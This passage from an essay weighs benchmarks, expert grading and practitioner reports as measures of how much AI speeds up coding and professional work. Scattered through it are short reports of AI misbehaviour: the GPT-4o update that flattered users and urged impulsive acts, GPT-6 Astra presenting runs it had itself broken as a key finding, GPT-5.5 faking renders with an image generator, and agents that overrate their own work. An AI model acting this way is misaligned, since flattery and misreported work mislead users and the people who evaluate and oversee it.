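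This model assumes that researchers spend the same share of their time coding as before. If extra code is of little use without more ideas and experiments, they might have moved to other work. AI must then have made coding much more than eight times as fast to produce the observed eightfold increase in code, and that speed-up would have freed a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement for other work, researchers would spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up would be enough. Kwa found that the estimate stays between 2.75x and 2.91x over a wide range of assumptions about how well code replaces other work. He notes that this is partly a coincidence, because an eightfold increase is close to the point where the two effects cancel out.

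Kwa's estimate fell to 2.3x–2.7x when he allowed for AI speeding up routine code more than critical code, and his central estimate is about 2.5x. The argument is weakest where it treats each new line of code as equivalent to an old one. A rough figure from METR's early-2025 trial is that AI needs 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job. If that is right, useful code increased only 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2x. The uplift would be even lower if researchers generate code that is of little use, or generate code because they enjoy it. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and Anthropic says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

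| Figure for Anthropic | What it refers to | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 8x | Code merged per engineer per day | Company records, reported by Anthropic |
| 4x | Output on usual kinds of projects | Median of staff estimates, reported by Anthropic |
| About 2.5x | A researcher's total output | Inferred from code by Kwa |
| About 1.55x | Company-wide labour speed-up | Greenblatt's guess, published by Redwood Research |
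| Below 2x | Overall pace of AI progress | Estimate by Anthropic |

Many of these figures are compatible. With Greenblatt's exponents, Kwa's simplest estimate of 2.83x would make AI research about 1.77 times as fast, so researchers could be nearly three times as productive while Anthropic's progress was less than twice as fast. Kwa and Greenblatt do disagree, since they give different estimates of nearly the same quantity. To settle this, Anthropic would need to find out how much of the extra code is useful.

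### From more code to more software

Two large studies have followed what happens to extra code at other companies and on public projects. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from Jellyfish, a company that helps firms track their engineering teams' work. The data cover about 300 million work events, including code changes, completed tasks and meetings, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

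Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare the change at each adopter with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. It relies on the assumption that, without the tools, the firms would have changed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton argue that this is reasonable because adoption dates depend a lot on how long security checks and legal approval take. Still, a firm that rushes to buy AI tools may also be making other changes.

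| Outcome | After adopting AI assistants | After adopting AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +5% | +23% |
| Completed tasks and projects | Small increase, not statistically significant | Small increase, not statistically significant |

For assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, only the increase in commits was statistically significant. All three increases in code were significant for agents, but the results rule out a rise in completed work of more than 12%. Code review seems to be a large part of the reason completed work didn't rise more. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and more of the code needed revision.

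To check whether firms completed larger tasks instead of more of them, Chen and Stratton predicted how long each task would take an engineer. They found no evidence that the average had changed. They also measured adoption by whole firms, where many engineers may not have used the tools. This makes all the effects smaller than they would be for individual users, but it does not easily explain why code increased more than completed work at the same firms.

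*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, rather than with a current non-user, who might be using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work independently.

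| Outcome | Level after adopting all three tools, relative to no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Software releases | 1.3x |

People may start using an AI tool just as they enter a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To reduce this problem, Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. This bias also would not easily explain why the effect is much smaller for releases than for code.

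In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer says he and his colleagues hear of developers doing in minutes what used to take a whole day. This could be true of writing code, even though releases increased by only 30%. The article attributes the difference to the human work that comes after coding.

Releasing more software does not necessarily mean that people use more of it. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps generally rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

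The two studies give very different effects on pull requests, 23% and about 150%. One covered everyone at firms that bought the tools, and the other covered individual adopters working on public projects. It is therefore hard to interpret a headline about how much code AI adds without knowing whose code the researchers counted.

The GitHub results are also a reason for caution about Kwa's method. If coding takes half of working time, his simplest formula would turn the 17.3-fold increase in lines of code into an uplift of √17.3 = 4.2x, while releases increased 1.3-fold. This is not a fair test, because some releases contain more improvements than others, and Anthropic counted only code merged into its codebase. But it shows how much an estimate based on lines of code can differ from one based on finished software.

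The difference could shrink if AI takes over more of the later work. Anthropic found that human review had become a bottleneck as staff produced more code, and it now has Claude check proposed changes before they are merged. In a test on past incidents with its chatbot's website, these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. If AI review became good enough for companies to rely on, releases could increase quickly without the models getting any better at writing code.

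## Can experts judge the quality of what AI produces?

Someone has to examine the work to judge its quality, because counts of lines of code or software releases don't measure it. Expert verdicts on finished work are also easier to check than estimates of how much AI speeds up work. Researchers have used these verdicts to find out how often code that passes automatic tests is good enough to use, and to compare AI with professionals in many other occupations.

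### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic tests with holistic grading on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects used in its first trial. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them as an agent, without human help. METR ran the agent's solutions through tests that the original developers had written and the agent had not seen. 38% of attempts passed, give or take 19 percentage points.

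METR staff also examined 15 of the solutions and judged that the project could not merge any of them (add them to its code) without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests.

| Problem | Share of the 11 solutions that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
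| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests mostly separated working code from broken code, as intended. But solutions that passed had the other problems about as often as those that failed. Someone writing a script for personal use may care much less about documentation and formatting than people working on a project with hundreds of contributors, and could have been happy with the same solutions.

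The rejected solutions still had some use. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix the ones that had passed, about a third of the time the original work had taken. The estimate is very rough, and METR's staff made it by comparing each solution with the human developer's finished version. A developer using the agent on new work would have to find the problems without one.

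Four solutions are also too few to estimate how often passing code is unusable. Even if maintainers would accept half of such solutions, a sample of four would contain no acceptable ones about 6% of the time. METR did not grade any human-written code the same way, so the experiment does not show how strict its staff were.

### What maintainers would merge

METR (2026) corrected both weaknesses with a larger study based on SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI model passes if its patch (a proposed change to the code) passes the project's tests. Four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches as they would in real life. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and covered 95 of the benchmark's problems.

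The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The other 32% weren't necessarily bad. On average, the maintainers considered the human patches 90% of the way to being acceptable, so they often seem to have disagreed with the original reviewers about finishing touches.

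METR used the 68% as a baseline, so if maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68 = 50%. Even after this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were about 24 percentage points lower than scores based on the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty in the baseline, which comes from 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human work could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. Redoing the adjustment with those limits gives a gap of about 16 to 30 points, so the main conclusion still holds.

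Maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, for breaking other parts of the project, and sometimes for not solving the problem at all. The reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because much of the additional working code was poorly written. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality. A model's gain on the benchmark can therefore be much larger or much smaller than its gain in work that maintainers would accept.

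The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer reviewing the patches, so we cannot tell whether pytest has unusually high standards or just had a strict reviewer.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests but only 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgements. These estimates are unstable because most SWE-bench problems are of similar length, but the difference was large for every model except the oldest, whose horizons were 4 and 2 minutes. METR found weaker evidence that the models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard, and this evidence mostly disappeared when METR included only models that were the best of their time.

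METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt at each problem, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the faults. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, so the gap may be quite different for today's agents. The study does show that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified does not mean a project could hand 60% of its problems to an agent and merge the results.

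### Comparing AI with professionals

Most occupations have no equivalent of a software test, so benchmarks of their work depend on human judgement. OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025 to test AI on the products of 44 occupations. These products include legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). Experts in each occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether the AI's is better, as good or worse.

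At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 with 38.8%, the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported. This is impressive, but it doesn't mean that the model could do almost half of the work of these occupations, because the tasks are separate pieces of work with a clear request. The win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Losing because a brief is slightly less elegant counts the same as losing because a care plan would harm the patient.

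*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) applies a similar standard to whole freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing up a floor plan. For each of the 240 projects, human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered, and good enough for a client to accept. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work meets this standard.

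The best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, a month after Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 47.6% on GDPval. Experts judge whether AI's work matches a professional's on both benchmarks, so most of this difference must come from the tasks. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, which often require specialised software and many connected files that AI handled badly at the time. Even a carefully graded result on one kind of work may therefore not hold for another.

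The rate has risen quickly since then. The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the latest one from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date | Leading agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
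| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

With 240 projects, chance could move the latest figure by about six points either way, much less than the increase. But part of the increase came from the setup around the models. By July, the agents could operate more than 30 professional programs on a virtual desktop, and had up to 24 hours and $150 for each project. A second agent also reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and sent it back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found this useful because the agents that do the work tend to overrate it.

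Researchers who calculate time horizons assume that AI does worse on tasks that take people longer, but agents' success on these projects did not fall as human working time rose. An agent may fail to transcribe music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet take only minutes to produce digital art that would take a person hours. A time horizon measured on coding tasks therefore can't be applied to freelance work in general.

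### Which standard the work has to meet

An expert's verdict on AI work depends heavily on what "good enough" means. In an MIT study described by Fortune (2026), graders scored AI's work from 1 to 9, where 7 meant "minimally sufficient", or usable without edits. AI models reached that score on about 65% of tasks in late 2025. Their chance of reaching a 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50%, however long the task. A manager who only needs usable work and one who needs excellent work could reach opposite decisions about using AI from the same results.

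Epoch AI used its own staff's standard to judge the models' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October test in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks from five areas of Epoch's work, including graphic design, short research reports and research project design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

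The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would reject or send back the work on every task. MIT's figure of about two-thirds is not comparable, because it is the share of tasks on which the work was usable, not the share of requirements met.

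Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. If the chance of meeting each requirement rises to 90%, the model will meet all ten 35% of the time, and if it rises to 99%, the model will meet all ten 90% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows why usable work may stay rare for a long time while the average score climbs, and then become common quite suddenly.

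In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with six newer models. None met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is built from benchmark scores. Leading the index therefore doesn't show that a model can do the work of the people who compile it.

Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and Epoch had already removed one that AI could do. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that AI can do makes sense if the aim is to find out what it still cannot do. But if Epoch keeps doing this, the remaining tasks will always look unautomated, even as AI takes over more of the job.

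### How often experts agree

How far to trust verdicts like these depends mainly on whether graders know who did the work, whether they apply a stated standard, how much time they have, how many of them judge each piece, and whether they judge human work the same way.

Several graders are needed because experts often disagree. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a research note whose figures match GDPval's, reports 71% agreement between human experts. In METR's study, the maintainers rejected almost a third of patches that somebody had once judged good enough to merge. A single verdict on one piece of work is therefore weak evidence, though neither figure means that expert judgement is worthless.

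Suppose graders choose between "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and each is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. Two graders agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If they agree 71% of the time, *p* is about 0.82. The majority of three such graders is then right 92% of the time, and the majority of five 96%.

The gains from pooling five graders' votes depend on the graders making different mistakes. If an attractive layout leads all five to overrate a piece of work, the vote will only make the wrong verdict look more certain. Some disagreement also reflects taste, in which case there is no correct answer for the majority to find. For example, one designer may reasonably prefer a plain chart and another a detailed one.

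Agreement is also highest for weaker models, whose work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. So as AI improves, verdicts on single pieces are likely to become noisier, and graders will have to judge more work to measure a difference of the same size.

Grading human work in the same way helps to distinguish strict grading from bad work. METR's maintainers rejected most of the AI patches they saw, but the human baseline shows that this was partly because the maintainers were strict or inconsistent. Adjusting for this baseline is still imperfect, because it assumes that reviewers are equally likely to be too hard on AI patches and human ones.

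### Votes for length and polish

Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023, ranks models by votes from ordinary users. A visitor types a prompt, two models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. The site has far more graders than any study of experts, but it sets no standard for judging answers, and nobody checks whether voters noticed mistakes.

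Voters tend to prefer longer answers and answers with more formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type. This can be reasonable, because a longer answer may contain more useful detail. But a developer can also make a model write longer answers without making it more capable. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation that differed from the released version.

The site converts votes into scores, and a model that leads another by *D* points is expected to beat it with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)). Suppose two models give equally accurate answers, but one wins 57% of the votes only because it writes more. It will score 49 points higher, and readers of the ranking would probably take this as a difference in ability.

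In August 2024 the site's operators introduced a correction called style control. They fit a formula to all the votes, in which the logarithm of the odds that the first model wins is *a* − *b* + *γx*. Here *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two models, and *x* is the difference in length between their answers. The number *γ* measures how much voters reward length, and similar terms cover headings, lists and bold type. The corrected ranking uses only *a* and *b*, so it estimates which model would win if both answers had the same style. In the example, *γx* accounts for the whole lead, so the two models are tied in the corrected ranking.

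Length had by far the largest effect of the features in the correction. After the correction, small models such as GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. We would expect this if some models had owed part of their position to presentation.

The correction can also remove too much. If better models write longer answers because they include more useful information, the formula counts some of their real advantage as style. It also adjusts only for features the operators can count, such as length and formatting, so a flattering tone or a confident mistake can still win votes.

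In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, graders preferred coherent but wrong recommendations, which suggests that polish can sway even experts. Graders with a stated standard at least have to judge whether the work does what the client wanted, and good formatting is less likely to sway that judgement.

### Knowing that AI did the work

Graders may also judge the same work differently once they know who made it. In *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* (2023), Zhang and Gosline asked people to rate advertising and campaign texts by professionals and by GPT-4. People who did not know the source preferred the AI's texts. Knowing the source narrowed the gap, mainly because people rated a text more highly when they knew a human expert had written it.

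The direction of the bias can differ between graders. A maintainer who has spent months rejecting careless AI patches may look harder for faults in the next one, while an AI enthusiast may excuse its faults. If graders do not know the source, neither attitude can affect the comparison.

Hiding the source is not always possible. METR acknowledges that its maintainers might have recognised the human patches, which were already part of their projects, or noticed mistakes and habits typical of AI. Hiding the source should get easier as AI's work comes to resemble people's. In a survey summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, US adults correctly identified images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%, barely better than guessing.

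### Errors that take time to find

Some faults appear only when an expert opens the files and checks how the work was done. For one freelance project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. The pictures looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made them with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen.

GPT-6 Astra made a less visible mistake in Epoch's October test. While running a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader of the report could easily have believed this, because models do often fail. They would have had to examine the failed runs to find out why the answers were missing.

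Written work can have many small faults of this kind. In an earlier test for Epoch AI, the researcher Anson Ho had Claude Opus 4.5 analyse some data and write an article about the results. The article looked fine on the surface but had so many problems with style and factual accuracy that, even after two rounds of staff comments, he would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

Suppose 40% of a model's reports contain a serious error, and a grader who reads quickly catches a quarter of those errors. The grader will accept 90% of the reports, although only 60% are sound. If only 20% of the next model's reports are faulty, the same grader will accept 95%. The grader overrates both models and sees an improvement of only 5 percentage points, although the share of sound reports has risen by 20.

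Adding more graders does little to correct for rushed grading, because graders in a hurry tend to miss the same hidden errors. Ordinary disagreement makes some verdicts too harsh and others too favourable, but too little time makes nearly all of them too favourable. Enough time to check the work is also the feature most likely to be missing from everyday practitioner reports, because people often use AI to avoid spending hours on a task.

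### AI as the grader

Careful human grading is expensive, so researchers have tried using AI instead. On GDPval, an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. But it agreed with them less often when grading the work of capable OpenAI models, so a company that uses one of its own models to grade another may get a misleading result.

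The Center for AI Safety built a more elaborate grader for freelance projects. This agent opened the AI's work and the professional's in real applications and judged whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it matched the human verdicts on four older models, which had an average automation rate of 3.3%. They then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Automation rate according to people | According to the AI grader |
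|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The researchers think the grader failed because checking a project properly requires the same skills as doing it. An agent that struggles with 3D software will struggle both to build the 3D bathroom and to notice that someone else's is fake.

A high rate of agreement can hide an error of this size. If the grader accepted every GPT-5.5 project that people had accepted, it must also have accepted about one in eight of those they had rejected. It would then have agreed with people on 88% of projects and still made the model look almost three times as capable as it was. When few projects succeed, a grader that is only occasionally wrong can accept more failed projects than successful ones.

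The AI grader ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it can still help researchers see which of two models is better. It could also save experts some work. It accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, and people could have re-examined those and a random sample of the rest much faster than they could judge all 240.

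## When hands-on judgement and benchmarks disagreed, which was right?

Practitioners' opinions have conflicted several times with test results or with predictions drawn from them, and in some cases later events showed which was closer to the truth. Both can also be wrong. Before METR's early-2025 trial, rising benchmark scores and the developers' own impressions suggested that AI would speed the developers up, but it slowed them down in the trial.

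| Date | Subject | Hands-on evidence | Tests, or predictions based on them | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Radiology | Reading scans took up about a third of hospital radiologists' time | AI would soon read scans better than people | The US now has more radiologists than in 2016 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4o update | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off | Good evaluations and user ratings | OpenAI withdrew the update within days |
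| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | Users found the public model disappointing | Second place on Chatbot Arena | The public version ranked 32nd |
| July 2025 | AI-written bug reports | A maintainer found most of them worthless | Fast-rising scores on security tests | Skilled users with better tools found real bugs |
| July 2025 | Competition mathematics | Experts had thought a gold medal very unlikely | Fast-rising scores on mathematics tests | AI models reached the gold-medal standard |
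| October 2025 | Coding agents | A leading programmer found them not useful | Steadily rising scores on coding tests | He delegated most of his coding by December |

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

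OpenAI's standard evaluations of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness looked good overall. In an A/B test, a small share of users got the new model and seemed to like it. Staff who specialise in model behaviour had also spent a lot of time with the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off. They did not call the problem sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI followed the users' response and launched the model.

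By Sunday 27 April it was clear that this had been a mistake. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it appeared, because it judged the model partly by the same kind of user rating that the update had added to its training. A model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings should be expected to please users, whether or not it is good for them. OpenAI believes that adding these ratings also helped weaken the training signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

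The users in the A/B test also had hands-on experience, so this case does not simply show that human judgement is more reliable than numbers. But they mostly reacted to single answers, while the expert testers compared the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave.

OpenAI knew about the testers' misgivings before the launch, and its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. The staff could have turned these vague misgivings into a test, for instance by describing 100 obviously bad plans to both the old and new versions and counting how many each one endorsed. If the old version endorsed 20 and the new one 40, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

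It is harder to say whether OpenAI should have stopped the launch based on the testers' concerns alone, because it has not published how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. Even a complete record would be short, since OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its release. The company has since said it will block launches over this kind of concern even when A/B tests look good.

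### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Earlier that month, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and promoted its second place on Chatbot Arena. According to *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025), several testers soon reported that the model did much worse elsewhere. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, replied that other companies needed a few days to get the software that runs the model working properly.

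This was plausible, because technical details can affect results a lot. The testing company Artificial Analysis raised the score of a smaller Llama 4 model from 36 to 43 just by accepting answers in a different format, but Maverick's score only rose from 49 to 50.

The main reason for the difference was that Meta had entered a conversation-tuned version, which wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. In a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), the site's operators said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model. They then added the public version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

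A fall from second to 32nd makes the public model look worse than it was, because neighbouring models often had almost the same score. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page places it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time. The disappointed users were right that it wasn't one of the two best models, but it was still fairly good.

The users' judgement conflicted with the leaderboard Meta advertised but matched results on some other benchmarks. In a test of how well models follow long, complicated stories, Maverick scored 28.1% on texts of 120,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

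*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the release. The site let a few companies do this and publish only the best result. If all 27 versions were equally good and luck moved each score by about 10 points either way (one standard deviation), the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. That corresponds to winning 53% of votes against an equally good model, instead of 50%.

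More votes should shrink an advantage that comes from luck, but will not shrink one that comes from a style voters like. Companies can also use the site's data to learn what voters like. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of this data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers have an interest in the matter because they work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and enters its own models on the site. However, the site's operators confirmed the main fact about Llama 4.

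The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. But people already had reason to doubt the results before this admission. Within about two days of the release, Meta had acknowledged using an experimental version, and the site's own correction for style had moved that version from second place to fifth. Anyone could also download the public model and try it.

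### Radiologists and image-reading software

The disagreement about radiology lasted much longer. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He considered it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than humans within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*).

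Test results soon seemed to support him. In 2017, researchers released CheXNet, a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies have since produced models that beat radiologists on benchmarks for hundreds of diseases.

Radiology models often do worse in hospitals than on benchmarks. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that performance can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that did not supply the training data. The training data also tend to leave out blurry images and patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. Most models look for one condition in one type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work.

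Even for doctors, test results may be weak evidence of how well they work with patients. In a study of 27 doctors who read mammograms (X-rays of the breast), accuracy on a standard test set had essentially no correlation with accuracy on real patients.

Some of the evidence against Hinton's prediction was available when he made it. American clinics had been using an earlier kind of software to find breast cancer since the late 1990s, after it did well in trials. Researchers analysed 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors ordered 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, doctors who saw the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group reading the same films without the prompts found 68%. Many of the doctors who saw the prompts seem to have assumed that a film showed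 no cancer if the software flagged nothing.

A 2012 study followed radiologists at three hospitals and found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors and patients, teaching, and reviewing requests. If AI had read all the images and nobody had needed to check its readings, the same workload would still have required 64% as many radiologists. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and if the other work grew in proportion, that figure would rise to 80%.

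But the calculation depends heavily on the 36%. One of Mousa's readers objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans. If reading took 80% of their time, complete automation would cut the number of radiologists needed to 25% of the original, even with the larger caseload.

So far nothing like this has happened. The number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. Average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and there were 7,469 open radiology jobs in May 2026. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, a commentary by Jones (2026), discusses the Bay Area's shortage of 600 imaging technologists. That shortage is much weaker evidence, because technologists operate the scanners and Hinton was talking about the doctors who read the results.

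AI has still changed radiologists' work. It can now detect abnormalities, measure tumours, move urgent scans to the front of the queue and draft a preliminary interpretation (Wu, *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, 2026). But the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which detections are false.

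Demand for radiologists is also limited evidence about what AI can do, because insurance would keep even a perfect model from replacing many of them. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, and malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover software that works alone.

Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis and that he expects radiologists to work with AI. Gans, who was in the room in 2016, makes a similar distinction. Predicting whether AI would learn to read images was within Hinton's expertise, but whether to stop training radiologists also depended on many things outside it. His prediction about image analysis has held up better than his advice about training, although AI still reads only some kinds of scan well enough for hospitals to use.

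### Karpathy's two verdicts on coding agents

Practitioners have also been too pessimistic. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast of 17 October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and used to lead AI at Tesla, said coding agents were "just not net useful" for his work on nanochat, a project for training a small chatbot. According to the transcript in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he had written his own routine for synchronising parts of the training, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They also added error handling he did not need and used outdated functions.

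Fortune (2025) also reported his broader views that artificial general intelligence was at least a decade away and that the industry was pretending its models were amazing when their output was "slop".

Karpathy changed how he worked within two months. Fortune (2026) reported that he had been writing about 80% of his code and leaving the rest to agents, but noticed in December that the shares had reversed. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted on 26 February, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". In March he said he had hardly typed a line of code since December.

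These verdicts are compatible because the tools changed between them. The writer and programmer Paul Ford, whom Willison also quotes, noticed that Anthropic's Claude Code "suddenly got much better" in November. Karpathy was probably right in October that agents did not help with nanochat, which was unusual code written by an exceptionally good programmer. But anyone who concluded from this that agents would be useless for years would have been badly wrong.

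It's less clear that Karpathy himself was wrong about the future. Willison noted at the time that Karpathy used "agent" to mean something like an employee or an intern. A coding agent can write most of a programmer's code and still be far from that, so his switch in December does not refute his claim that such agents would take a decade.

The change was partly predictable from benchmarks. During 2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems, rose from about 72% to 81%. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems where 1 is the level of human experts, the best score rose from 0.61 to 1.13. METR's time horizons were also doubling every few months. Someone following these trends in October had good reason to expect agents to become much more useful soon, but no particular reason to expect it in December.

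Steady progress on tests can lead to a sudden change in how people work, because delegating a task saves time only above a certain success rate. Suppose a task takes a programmer an hour by hand or half an hour to delegate and check, and the programmer redoes any failures by hand. With an older model that succeeds 45% of the time, delegating takes 63 minutes on average, which is slower than working by hand. With a newer model that succeeds 55% of the time, it takes 57 minutes. A sensible programmer would go from delegating none of these tasks to delegating all of them, although the newer model is only six minutes faster per task than the older one.

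The share of code that Karpathy delegates is therefore a poor measure of how much the models improved. He seems to agree that speed was not the main change. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, he said in January that the main effect was that he could do more, including projects that had not been worth the effort before. He called the change a "net huge improvement" but still expected a lot of hype.

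### Good and bad bug reports at curl

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, had very different experiences with AI in 2025. Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and the project used to pay people who found security flaws in it. The payments attracted people who submitted AI-written reports without checking them. In July 2025, Stenberg wrote in his blog post *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of the year's reports were AI slop, and that only about 5% of all reports had turned out to describe a real vulnerability.

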